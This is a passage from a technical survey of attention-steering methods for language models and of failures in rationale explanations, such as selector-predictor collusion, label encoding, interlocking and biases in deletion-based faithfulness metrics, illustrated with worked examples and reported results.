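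Too much emphasis on an instruction can make a model neglect the rest of the prompt. When PASTA steered GPT-J, an older model, the share of answers in valid JSON rose from 28.83% to 91.50%, but the share of answers that gave the correct occupation in valid JSON fell from 25.09% to 18.63%. SpotLight, another steering method, steers all heads instead of searching for the best ones, but only as far as needed to give the instruction a chosen minimum share of attention (*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, 2025).

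### AutoPASTA: the model chooses the sentence

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, replaced the user's marks with the model's own choice. Their method, AutoPASTA, has three steps:

1. The model reads a question and a passage, and copies out the sentence that supports the answer.
2. A small separate model compares the copy with every sentence in the passage and picks the closest match, so small copying errors do no harm.
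3. The language model answers the question from the original prompt, while PASTA steers its attention to the matched sentence.

If a question requires several facts, the model picks a sentence for each. One example question is about the length of the tidal estuary on which the town of Branford lies. Vicuna-7B answered "Long Island Sound" without steering, but correctly answered "110 miles" with AutoPASTA.

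Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested three models on two question-answering datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They used 1,000 questions from each dataset to choose which attention heads to steer, and tested on the remaining 6,189 from Natural Questions and 4,190 from HotpotQA. In the main experiment, every prompt included a passage known to contain the answer. One baseline asked the question directly. The other, iterative prompting, asked the model for the key sentence, as the steering method does, but added that sentence to the end of the passage instead of steering attention.

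Llama 3 70B Instruct scored an average of 56.33 with AutoPASTA, compared with 48.38 with iterative prompting. The paper reports this gain as 7.95%, meaning percentage points. The gain over direct prompting was 8.56 points. The averages combine exact match, which requires the answer to be identical to the reference, with token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words.

A test with the smaller Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA separates the effects of choosing a sentence and steering attention.

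| Method | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 42.58 |
| Chosen sentence added to the prompt | 42.10 |
| Attention steered to the whole passage | 54.88 |
| Attention steered to the chosen sentence | 58.08 |

Steering towards the whole passage accounts for 12.30 of the 15.50 points gained, and choosing a sentence adds only 3.20. Part of the gain may come from shorter answers, because exact match gives no credit for a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Token F1 also rose, from 63.30 to 75.41, but it too penalises extra words.

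The choice of heads made a large difference. Llama 3 70B scored 50.90% exact match on HotpotQA with heads chosen on that dataset, but 58.32% with heads chosen on Natural Questions. A search over 1,000 examples therefore does not reliably find the best heads, even for the task the examples come from.

AutoPASTA also helped less when the prompt included irrelevant text. On Natural Questions, it raised Vicuna-7B's exact match score by 9.53 points when the only passage in the prompt was the one with the answer, and by 4.32 points when Zhang, Yu and colleagues added four other passages from a search system.

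### Spectral attention steering: changing the keys

PASTA and AutoPASTA are hard to combine with FlashAttention, a widely used program that makes attention faster and saves memory. PASTA edits the full table of attention weights, but FlashAttention calculates attention in small blocks and never stores that table. For a prompt of 4,362 tokens, the table has about 19 million entries per head.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, change an earlier step of the calculation. Each token has a key vector k, and the position that is collecting information has a query vector q. The product q · k gives a raw score, which the model scales and converts into an attention weight. In simplified form, their method, SEKA, replaces the key of each highlighted token with

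k′ = k + g · P · k

The matrix P picks out the part of the key that lies along directions associated with relevance, and g sets how much to amplify it. Suppose a key is (3, 1), a query is (1, 2), and the second coordinate is the relevance direction. With g = 0.5, the key becomes (3, 1.5), and the raw score rises from 5 to 6. FlashAttention can then run as usual with the new key. Unlike PASTA, SEKA doesn't guarantee more attention to highlighted text. If the query were (1, −2), the same change would lower the score from 1 to 0.

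To find the relevance directions, Li and colleagues compared the keys of the same words when the text appeared alone, with a relevant question, and with an irrelevant one. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors and is the reason for "spectral" in the method's name. SEKA steers only heads whose keys change enough between relevant and irrelevant questions, with the threshold set using a validation set. A variant, AdaSEKA, learns directions from four datasets and combines them differently for each prompt.

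Li and colleagues tested five models on three of the PASTA tasks. The table shows the scores, as percentages, for the largest model from each family. "Conflicting facts" means that the prompt contains an old fact and a new one.

| Model and task | No steering | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA | AdaSEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, conflicting facts | 37.56 | 45.52 | 76.84 | 98.92 | 99.00 |
| Qwen3 14B, occupations | 85.22 | 90.94 | 88.46 | 90.28 | 91.22 |
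| Qwen3 14B, pronouns | 98.42 | 98.86 | 90.98 | 98.66 | 99.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B, conflicting facts | 45.34 | 48.72 | 68.30 | 98.86 | 92.48 |
| Gemma 3 12B, occupations | 91.26 | 92.90 | 94.72 | 93.04 | 91.14 |
| Gemma 3 12B, pronouns | 93.92 | 95.78 | 68.47 | 97.70 | 96.88 |

The gains were large for conflicting facts but small for the other two tasks, where these models already scored highly. Asterisks alone did almost as well as SEKA on those two tasks and sometimes slightly better, although they had made the older models perform worse in the PASTA experiments.

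The learned directions don't explain all of the improvement. On conflicting facts, Qwen3 4B scored 45.00% without steering, 94.96% with random directions in the selected heads, and 99.02% with the learned ones. Gemma 3 12B scored only 63.08% with random directions, so the learned directions mattered much more for that model.

SEKA added 0.03 seconds per prompt to a running time of 0.55 seconds, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds. With ten prompts at a time, PASTA raised memory use from 27.63 to 50.75 gigabytes, and SEKA barely changed it.

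Someone still has to choose the text to highlight. In one test, the answer was in one of 30 passages, and the models tended to miss it when it was near the middle. Steering towards the middle passages improved accuracy there, but steering towards all 30 sometimes made the problem slightly worse.

### Other ways to find the important text

A model's attention can also indicate which sentences are relevant. *SelfElicit* (Liu, Amjad et al., 2025) lets the model generate one token and averages the attention each sentence receives in the later half of the layers. It selects every sentence whose average is at least half the highest. It then places text markers around these sentences and tells the model that they are important, without editing any attention weights.

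On HotpotQA, SelfElicit raised the exact-match score of Llama 3.1 8B from 58.9% to 68.5%. Marking the entire text raised it only to 60.7%, so most of the gain on this dataset came from choosing the right sentences. Asking the model to copy out the evidence, then marking it, gave 66.3%, but took an average of 1.67 seconds per question across four datasets, compared with 0.26 seconds for SelfElicit.

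Related methods use attention patterns in other ways. *DySCO* (2026) builds on "retrieval heads", a small set of attention heads that find relevant text in the prompt, and scales attention as the model writes. V-Auto, from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), handles prompts with conflicting instructions. It sorts the heads in one layer into two groups by their attention patterns, then treats the parts of the prompt that each group attends to as the conflicting instructions.

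The important text can change as a model works on a problem, so ATAR, from *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), updates its choice of important tokens as it reasons. It did better on every benchmark than a version with a fixed choice. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (2026) selects relevant sentences from conversations between several language models and steers each model's attention to them, while keeping the full transcript available.

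*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that hides unneeded text instead of reducing its weight. The method divides a long text into numbered chunks of about 2,000 tokens. While the model reasons, it lists the chunks it needs, and the software hides the others. The model can also switch back to the whole text, or to only the question, the instructions and its own notes.

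The main aim is to save computation. Across 15 tasks, Gemma 4 31B attended to 45.8% fewer tokens, while its accuracy fell from 86.49% to 85.09%. Qwen 3.6 27B attended to 19.6% fewer, and its accuracy fell from 84.92% to 82.83%. Ho and colleagues had selected these tasks as suitable for the method. On six other sources, the method lowered accuracy or increased the number of attended tokens.

### How this differs from learning importance in training

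VMASK and select-then-predict models learn which features to use from labels on many examples. In AutoPASTA and SelfElicit, a pretrained model identifies the important text separately for each prompt. Labels may help to choose the attention heads or settings, but the model doesn't learn from them which sentences are important.

Run-time methods can work on a new question without a task-specific training set, but they depend on the model's existing ability to identify what matters. If the model misses an important sentence, AutoPASTA may steer it towards the wrong one. These methods are usually meant to make answers more accurate, and any readable explanation is a by-product.

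### Is the highlighted passage a faithful explanation?

In the AutoPASTA paper, "faithfulness" means that an answer agrees with the supplied text. An answer can meet this standard even if the model relied on a sentence other than the highlighted one, so better answers don't show that the highlights faithfully explain how the model reached its answers.

Steering changes the model's calculation, but the answer can still depend on text outside the highlighted sentence. For Vicuna-7B on Natural Questions, AutoPASTA steered 64 of 1,024 heads. The other 960 calculated attention as usual, and even the steered heads gave the remaining text some weight. Deleting the highlighted sentence and checking whether the answer changes would test more directly whether the answer depends on that sentence, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured only the quality of the answers.

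SelfElicit provides evidence that a model can find the relevant sentence without using it correctly. Later layers attended much more to the relevant evidence than to other text, even when the model's answer was wrong. For Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA, a random evidence sentence had a higher attention score than a random other sentence about 91% of the time. The scores are therefore good for locating evidence, but they don't show that the answer came from it.

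A model asked to name its evidence may also settle on an answer first and look for support afterwards, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls post-rationalization. The paper tested Command R+, a model that cites documents in its answers, by inserting statements from those answers into random documents. The model cited these documents in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The paper assumes that such citations indicate post-rationalization.

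*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeated this kind of test with other models. For its baseline model, the rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, only 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses text from the web, and 10.7% over four datasets. In the cases counted, only four inserted words connected the cited passage to the claim. These experiments tested citations rather than AutoPASTA's key sentences, but AutoPASTA also relies on the model to identify its evidence.

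*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) gives a more favourable result. GPT-4 and Gemini could reliably quote evidence from a text, and on most datasets they tended to get the label and the evidence wrong on the same texts. The models may have based their labels on the quoted evidence, but a difficult text could also cause both errors.

Hiding the other chunks, as Ho and colleagues do, gives stronger evidence that the model relied on the chunks it named, but the model can still get information from the hidden ones. The software hides chunks only in the layers that attend to the whole text, and the model's earlier notes stay visible. The model also processes the question with the full text visible before any chunks are hidden. Ho and colleagues suggest that the stored vectors for visible tokens may therefore contain indirect information about hidden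 ones.

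## When does a learned selection mislead?

A select-then-predict model can classify accurately and still give rationales that don't explain the labels. The selector may pass the label to the predictor through its choice of words. Researchers call this collusion in jointly trained classifiers and encoding in methods that learn to explain. Training can also get stuck on a poor early selection. Finally, the selector may find a pattern that predicts the labels in one dataset but is not a reason for them.

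### Collusion through punctuation

Suppose half of a set of reviews are positive and half are negative, and every review contains a full stop and a comma. The presence of either mark gives 0 bits of information about the label. But suppose the selector picks only the full stop from each positive review and only the comma from each negative one. In the selected text, "full stop and positive" and "comma and negative" each have a probability of 0.5, and the other combinations never occur:

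I(Z; Y) = 0.5 · log₂(0.5 / 0.25) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit

The predictor can now classify every review correctly, but only because the selector has already worked out the label. A penalty on length favours this solution, because a single mark is shorter than any phrase that describes the beer or film. A target length doesn't prevent it, since the selector can add filler words to reach the target.

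If a model selects only a punctuation mark, its predictor receives nothing else, so the guarantee of exclusion still holds and the rationale has perfect sufficiency. Liu and colleagues show a real example, which they describe as cherry-picked. A model trained on ratings of beers' appearance correctly classified one review as positive after selecting only a full stop.

In their account, selection can mislead because it can make two independent variables dependent. The selected texts depend on the selector as well as the dataset, but earlier research treated them as a fair sample of how features and labels occur together in the dataset. For example, the probability of a positive label given a full stop can be 0.5 in the dataset but higher among the selected features.

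A small accidental imbalance is enough to start the process. Suppose an untrained selector picks the full stop in 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones, and the comma in the rest. The selected mark carries only 0.007 bits of information about the label, but the predictor learns to predict "positive" with probability 0.55 when it sees a full stop and 0.45 when it sees a comma. For a positive review, the loss is then 0.60 with the full stop and 0.80 with the comma. Training therefore makes the selector pick the full stop in more positive reviews, which makes the predictor more confident, and the two effects reinforce each other.

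### What a predictor learns from random fragments

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a predictor could reach high accuracy with meaningless selections. For beer reviews labelled by aroma, they trained a selector only to meet the length and continuity targets, so it picked about 10% of each text without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to the accuracy of one trained on the full texts.

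To test whether the fragments contained enough sentiment to explain this result, the researchers gave them to the full-text predictor. It scored only about 58%, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the other predictor had learned to treat meaningless patterns as signs of the label. That predictor also generalised poorly to validation reviews.

The poor generalisation suggests memorisation rather than collusion. A code shared by selector and predictor would also work on new reviews, because the selector would apply it there too. No such code could develop in this experiment, since the selector received no training signal from the predictions. The experiment is good evidence that high training accuracy doesn't prove a selection is meaningful, but it doesn't measure how often selectors develop codes. The 58% may understate the sentiment in the fragments, because the full-text predictor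 had not trained on texts with 90% of the words missing.

### A2I: searching for the code with an attacker

Liu and colleagues' remedy, A2I ("attack to inspection and instruction"), adds a second selector, called the attacker. From each text, the attacker tries to pick words that make the predictor choose the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker only has to pick a full stop from a negative review. The predictor then trains on both selections:

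loss = label error on the selector's words + cross-entropy between (0.5, 0.5) and the prediction on the attacker's words

The second term trains the predictor to make uncertain predictions from the words the attacker selects. Training alternates between updating the predictor this way and improving the attacker. If the predictor relies on a phrase that appears only in positive reviews, the attacker cannot select it from a negative one, so the predictor can still make confident predictions from it.

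Reviews that contain both kinds of sentiment are harder. The attacker may pick genuine praise from a negative review, and the second term then teaches the predictor to treat this praise as neutral. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that a positive reason appears at least as often in positive texts as in negative ones. They calculate how confident the predictor becomes that such a phrase is positive:

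confidence = 1 − P₂ / (2 · P₁ + 2 · P₂)

P₁ is the share of positive texts that contain the phrase, and P₂ is the share of negative texts that do. With shares of 90% and 30%, the confidence is 0.875. Under their assumption, it never falls below 0.75.

Liu and colleagues don't apply this formula to punctuation, but a full stop that appears in every text also gives 0.75. A2I therefore still allows the punctuation code, but gives it a higher loss than a genuine reason. At a confidence of 0.75, the code's two loss terms add up to 1.12. A phrase found in only one class can bring the label error close to zero, which leaves a total of about 0.69 from the attacker's neutral words. Without the attacker, both solutions could reach a loss near zero, and training would not favour the phrase.

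To test the remedy, the researchers measured how often the attacker's words led the predictor to the opposite label. Adding the second loss term reduced the attacker's success rate on three sets of beer reviews from very high to around 50%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as random guessing. Some fall was to be expected, because A2I trains the predictor against this same attacker. The selections also matched human rationales more closely, which is more independent evidence, but each text result comes from a single training run.

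### Encoding the label in one pixel

Methods that learn to explain can fail in the same way. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X to select a single pixel from each picture of a handwritten digit. Its predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network that read whole pictures. Although one pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits, its position can, because a choice among 784 positions can carry up to 9.6 bits and identifying a digit takes only 3.3.

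The standard way of choosing settings favoured this solution. Jethani and colleagues looked for the smallest number of pixels that kept accuracy within 5% of the full network's, which for L2X was one. They also prove more generally that, for jointly trained explainers, the best solution under a length penalty selects at most one feature if the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features.

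Encoding can also hide a feature that determines which others matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan may be the most useful evidence, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose between the scan and the X-ray. The predictor can infer the level from this choice, so the explanation omits troponin even though it matters for every patient.

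On three artificial datasets with such a feature, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%, although it was relevant in every case.

### EVAL-X and REAL-X: predictors trained on random selections

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues developed EVAL-X, which trains a separate predictor on random selections of features. Each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, regardless of the input, so the pattern of kept features carries no information about the label and the predictor can learn only from their values. EVAL-X then tests this predictor on the features that an explainer selected. If it is much less accurate than the explainer's own predictor, the selections may contain a code.

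REAL-X uses the same idea during training. Its predictor trains only on random selections of features, and its selector learns to pick features that help the predictor. Because the predictor never adapts to the selector, the selector cannot learn to encode the answer in its choice of features. BASE-X, a comparison method, is trained the same way except that its predictor does adapt to the selector. The table gives percent accuracy on handwritten digits.

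| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The single pixels L2X selected were almost useless to EVAL-X, since guessing among ten digits would give about 10% accuracy. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X indicates that most of REAL-X's advantage comes from training the predictor on random selections. REAL-X also selected the controlling feature in every case on the artificial datasets. However, REAL-X trains its predictor the same way as EVAL-X, so it was likely to score well when evaluated by EVAL-X.

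A low EVAL-X score does not always indicate a code. INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation. Random selections from 784 pixels also almost never contain just one pixel, so EVAL-X was trained on almost no single-pixel inputs like L2X's. In an appendix, Jethani and colleagues report that EVAL-X performed similarly to separate models trained on each subset of features.

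Two radiologists also ranked the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. These rankings measure plausibility, but they suggest that preventing the selections from encoding the prediction made them more useful.

### Codes made of sensible words

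EVAL-X can miss a code that consists of informative words. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes such a code for film reviews. Given a classifier's predicted label, the method selects the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. In "The photography is brilliant, but I was bored", it might select "bored" if the prediction is negative and "brilliant" if it is positive. The method uses no information about how the classifier reached its prediction.

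The classifier's accuracy was 92.5%. Under EVAL-X, accuracy was 61.5% with one word selected in this way, 83.7% with ten, and 92.4% with 100. Hsia and colleagues treated a drop of more than ten points as a sign of encoding, so the test detected the code with one word but failed to detect it with ten or 100.

EVAL-X correctly rewards selecting "bored", because the word is evidence that a review is negative. It measures whether the selected words support the label, but it cannot show that the classifier used them or that the selection itself carries no extra information.

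*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding in terms of conditional dependence, so the definition covers this extra information. An explanation encodes the label if knowing which features the explainer selected helps to predict the label even after the values of those features are known. In the punctuation example, a review that contains a full stop has a 50% chance of being positive. If the selector also picked the full stop, the chance rises to 100%, so the selection encodes the label.

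The definition also covers the troponin example. If the explanation shows only the heart scan, the choice of the scan reveals that the troponin level was abnormal. If it also shows the troponin level, the choice adds no information. Puli and colleagues conclude that explanations without encoding contain all the informative inputs used to produce them. This standard is hard for short rationales to meet. In "I expected a brilliant film, but it bored me", a selector that picks only "bored me" may have used "expected" to reject "brilliant". If so, it would have to show "expected" too.

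Puli and colleagues prove that three existing scores, EVAL-X, ROAR and FRESH, do not rank explanations without encoding above those with it. ROAR and FRESH train a new model on the selected features, and this model can learn the encoding from its training data. Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, ranks the explanations correctly, and they used it to find encoding in large language models' explanations of the sentiment of film reviews.

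### Interlocking: when a poor selection persists

A selection can also be poor without containing a code. One cause is interlocking, in which the predictor adapts to a poor early selection and the selector then keeps making it. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analysed this problem mathematically.

The example has two sentences, A and B, and A is more informative. The table lists the loss for each combination of selector and predictor.

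| | Predictor adapted to A | Predictor adapted to B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks B | 20 | 2 |

The loss is lowest, at 1, when the selector and predictor both use A. If training starts with both using B, the loss is 2. Switching only the selector to A raises the loss to 10, and switching only the predictor raises it to 20, so neither network can improve alone.

Changing the selection gradually does not help either. Suppose the selector picks A with probability p, and the predictor always adapts to whichever sentence gives the lower average loss. As p rises from 0, the loss increases from 2 to a peak of 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1 at p = 1. Yu and colleagues prove that the loss is concave in the selection probabilities, so it can have low points at the extremes with a peak between them. It is concave because the average loss of any fixed predictor is a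 straight line in p, and the minimum of several straight lines is concave. There may be no peak if one predictor can handle both sentences well, which fits Dai and Goebel's finding that weaker models have more trouble.

To reduce the problem, A2R ("attention-to-rationale") adds a second predictor during training. This predictor receives the whole text, weighted by attention, and the same weights determine which sentences the selector picks. The selector learns from the second predictor's errors and from the difference between the two predictions, so it can get feedback on sentences it doesn't select. Only the original predictor remains after training, and it is still guaranteed to receive only the selected text.

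Yu and colleagues tested A2R by deliberately causing interlocking. They first trained a predictor only on the opening sentence of each beer review, then trained the full model to predict ratings for aroma or palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). The opening sentence usually describes appearance, and it contained the human rationale in at most 0.5% of test reviews. The table shows how often, in percent, each model still selected the opening sentence. "Original" is the design of Lei and colleagues.

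| Passes on opening sentences | Aroma, original | Aroma, A2R | Palate, original | Palate, A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 10.4 | 63.9 | 27.5 |
| 15 | 31.2 | 35.7 | 83.1 | 58.0 |
| 20 | 80.5 | 41.5 | 100.0 | 97.0 |

A2R helped in most cases but not in the hardest one, where a version that trained the selector only through attention also failed, selecting the opening sentence 97.3% of the time. Yu and colleagues suggest that the predictor's gradients had become too small for it to recover. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) notes that A2R is not guaranteed to avoid interlocking and requires tuning the weight on the difference between the two predictions.

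The original model's accuracy on aroma fell only from 82.6% to 76.8% between 10 and 20 passes, while its use of the opening sentence rose from 14.5% to 80.5%. Someone tracking only accuracy could easily miss how much the rationales had changed.

### Shortcuts in the data

A selector can also choose features that predict the label in the dataset but are not the reason for it. Yu and colleagues found this in beer reviews, where ratings of different aspects of a beer are correlated. When they trained the original model on palate ratings, it selected comments about aroma in more than 20% of reviews for the first six passes through the data.

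Interlocking can make a model keep using a shortcut even when a better feature is available. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues added a comma or full stop to the start of each review so that the mark matched the aroma label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. In all three cases, the comments about aroma predicted the label better than the mark did. The original model selected the opening sentence in 12.6% of test reviews with a 70% match, but in 99.9% with an 80% match. A2R reduced the rate at 80% to 29.8%.

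Better training cannot help if the shortcut predicts the labels as well as the real reason does, as with the two rules in the five-by-five images. If praise of the aroma and praise of the palate always appeared in the same reviews, the training data would look identical whichever one the palate rating depended on, so a method that uses only these data would be wrong in one case. If comments about aroma were slightly more predictive, a method that maximises mutual information would choose them even if the rating depended on the palate comments.

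Every remedy therefore needs outside information or an additional assumption. For example, to pick beer reviews whose aspect ratings diverged, Lei and colleagues needed ratings for the other aspects and had to know that those aspects were the likely shortcuts.

Invariant rationalization, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses data from several groups, called environments. These could be reviews from different websites or years. The method looks for a selection for which the same predictor is best in every environment:

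P(Y | Z, environment) = P(Y | Z)

Suppose comments about palate match the palate rating 80% of the time on each of two equally large websites. Comments about aroma match the palate rating 95% of the time on one website and 75% on the other, or 85% overall. An ordinary selector would select the comments about aroma because they match more often overall. Invariant rationalization would select the comments about palate because their relationship with the rating is the same on both websites.

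The method works only if the shortcut varies between environments and the real reason doesn't. If comments about aroma matched the rating 85% of the time on both websites, the method would accept them. It could also reject the real reason if reviewers on the two websites used different standards for palate. Someone also has to supply the environments, even though the method doesn't require anyone to mark words.

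The remedies for collusion and encoding don't remove shortcuts. REAL-X's predictor can learn a shortcut from random selections, because the shortcut is present in the selected values. A2I relies on the assumption that a real reason appears more often in one class, and it has trouble with shortcuts because they do too. Liu and colleagues limit their claims to clean data and use the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues had selected.

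A rationale that contains a shortcut can still be useful to a reader. If a model selects comments about aroma to predict the palate rating, someone who knows the task can recognise the problem. But if the selector chooses a full stop as part of a code, the reader can learn very little about why it was chosen.

### Which failures affect global masks?

The punctuation code cannot arise in VMASK because each word has the same keep-probability in every text. A full stop is as likely to be kept in a positive review as in a negative one, so whether it is kept gives no information about the label. VMASK also cannot hide a controlling feature as L2X can. If a global mask removed the troponin column, the choice between the scan and the X-ray would also be the same for every patient, so it could not reveal the missing value.

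A global mask can still pass on some information through gaps. Suppose each text is just the word "good" or the word "bad", and the mask always keeps "good" and always removes "bad". The classifier can then recognise "bad" from the gap. VMASK's reference value of 0.5 doesn't favour this solution, because it penalises always removing a word as much as always keeping it. A lower reference value would penalise removal less than keeping, and so favour using the gap as a signal.

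E-VarM is more vulnerable to codes because it reads the whole text before choosing the mask. It can give the same word a high keep-probability in positive texts and a low one in negative texts, which is enough to create the punctuation code.

Interlocking can affect both methods. If a word's keep-probability falls close to zero early in training, the classifier rarely receives the word and learns little about how to use it. VMASK's penalty works against this by pushing keep-probabilities back towards 0.5.

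Global masks are as vulnerable to shortcuts as select-then-predict models. VMASK gives a high score to any word that helps to predict the training labels, whether or not the word is a reason for them. A suspicious word can be easy to notice in its single list of scores, but only if the word would be suspicious in every text. "Aroma" would not look out of place on a list for beer reviews, and the list would not show that the model was using it to predict the palate rating.

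## Does this training make a model easier to explain?

Methods such as VMASK and saliency-guided training aim to make classifiers easier to explain, and most of the evidence that they succeed is better deletion scores. Researchers developed these scores to compare explanation methods on a single model. If two explanations describe the same prediction by the same model, the one with the higher score has found words that matter more to that prediction. If the models differ, a higher score can also mean that the higher-scoring model depends on fewer words.

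### Comparing two models with one score

Suppose two classifiers read "A clever, moving and funny film". Classifier A relies only on "clever", while classifier B can use any of the three words of praise. Both classifiers' explanations rank "clever" first, "moving" second and "funny" third. This ranking is accurate for A, but any other order of the three words would be equally good for B.

| Words removed | Probability of positive, A | Probability of positive, B |
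|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "clever" | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| "clever", "moving" | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| All three | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Deletion score** | **0.34** | **0.14** |

Classifier A scores more than twice as high as B, although it is more brittle. If the reviewer had misspelled "clever", A's prediction would have been no better than a guess, while B would still have classified the review with near certainty.

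Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use two linear models to demonstrate the problem, because their exact explanations are easy to calculate. Each model adds up four features, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. When all four features are 1, both models output 1. Removing the features one at a time in the correct order, largest weight first, lowers the first model's output by a running total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. (This version of the score divides by the number of removals, not by that number plus one.) Both explanations are perfect, but the model that spreads its reliance more widely scores lower.

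The way a model combines features also affects the best possible score. In another example, that score is 0.60 if the output stays high as long as either feature of a pair is present, and 0.925 if the model needs both features of each pair.

Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that compared deletion scores across models, including Chen and Ji's VMASK paper and the paper that introduced IvRA. They accept that relying on fewer features may be desirable, but argue that researchers should measure it separately, for example with entropy. A short list of words describes classifier A more completely than classifier B, so VMASK's higher scores may reflect a real benefit, but those scores don't show that LIME describes a VMASK classifier more accurately.

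The proposed remedy rescales each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could give for that model and input:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The possible scores run from 0.50 to 0.75 for the first linear model and from 0.35 to 0.90 for the second. Rescaling each range to run from 0 to 1 gives both perfect explanations a score of 1. A raw score of 0.725 becomes 0.90 for the first model but only 0.68 for the second. Finding the exact limits takes too long for most texts, since even ten words have more than 3.6 million possible orders. An approximate search that keeps only the most promising orders took about a minute for a text of 100 features.

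Rescaling changed some rankings of models much more than others. The rank correlation between the original and rescaled comprehensiveness scores was 0.25 on news texts and 0.93 on film reviews, where 1 means the same ranking. Rankings of explanation methods within one model changed less, with correlations of 0.81 or more. These experiments used ordinary classifiers, so they don't show how rescaling would affect VMASK's results.

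Some models were still easier to explain than others after rescaling. With the best explanation method, a BERT classifier scored 0.75 and a RoBERTa classifier scored 0.44, although both were trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suggest that explanation methods assume features act independently, which may be truer of some models than others. Training on learned importance could therefore make a model easier to explain by making its features interact less. Rescaled scores would be a better test of this than the original ones.

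### Removing features and training again

Another problem, which rescaling doesn't solve, is that a text with missing words is unlike the texts a classifier was trained on. The classifier's confidence may fall because the missing words were important, or because the text differs from its training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant value, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained enough information to classify most pictures, and most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar input.

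Their method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), uses retraining to test explanations:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test picture by importance.
2. Replace a chosen share of the top-ranked pixels with a constant value.
3. Train a new model on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy after random removal.

Removing the features that a good ranking places highest should lower accuracy more than removing features at random. In experiments by Hooker and colleagues, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third common method did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

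ROAR has a problem with redundant features. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", an accurate explanation may rank only "great" as important. Once "great" is removed, a retrained model can still use "liked", so accuracy stays high and the explanation looks poor. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) therefore recalculate the ranking with the retrained model after each removal, so that "liked" can move to the top and be removed next. Their score is based on the gap between the accuracy curves for ranked and random removal. It is 0% if the ranking does no better than chance and 100% if the first removal eliminates everything the model could learn from the words.

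Even in this version, the choice of which words to remove can reveal the label. Suppose the method removes "bad" from negative reviews, where it supports the label, but leaves it in positive ones. A retrained model can then learn to associate "bad" with positive reviews. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but can't make it look more faithful.

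In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a different weakness in image tests. They altered importance maps without using any information about the model or the data. ROAR scores often improved, even though such changes cannot add information about the model. They trace the improvement to a bias towards blurry maps, which also affects a variant called ROAD. Puli and colleagues also proved that ROAR can fail to penalise encoding, which is another reason for caution.

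ROAR is also poorly suited to testing the claim about VMASK, because each accuracy comes from a new model and the claim is about the classifier that trained with masks. Madsen and colleagues say their own test also evaluates a type of model rather than one trained copy. With each of these methods, researchers still have to test either the original model on unfamiliar inputs or a different model on familiar ones.

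### Models that have trained with missing words

Unfamiliar inputs also complicate comparisons between ordinary training and mask training. Like saliency-guided training, VMASK trains a classifier on incomplete texts, which is likely to improve its sufficiency and post-hoc accuracy scores even if the explanations are no more accurate.

The deletion score can be biased in the opposite direction. An ordinary classifier may lose confidence simply because removing words breaks the text, and this raises its score. The hypothetical results below, for removing five words, show an example.

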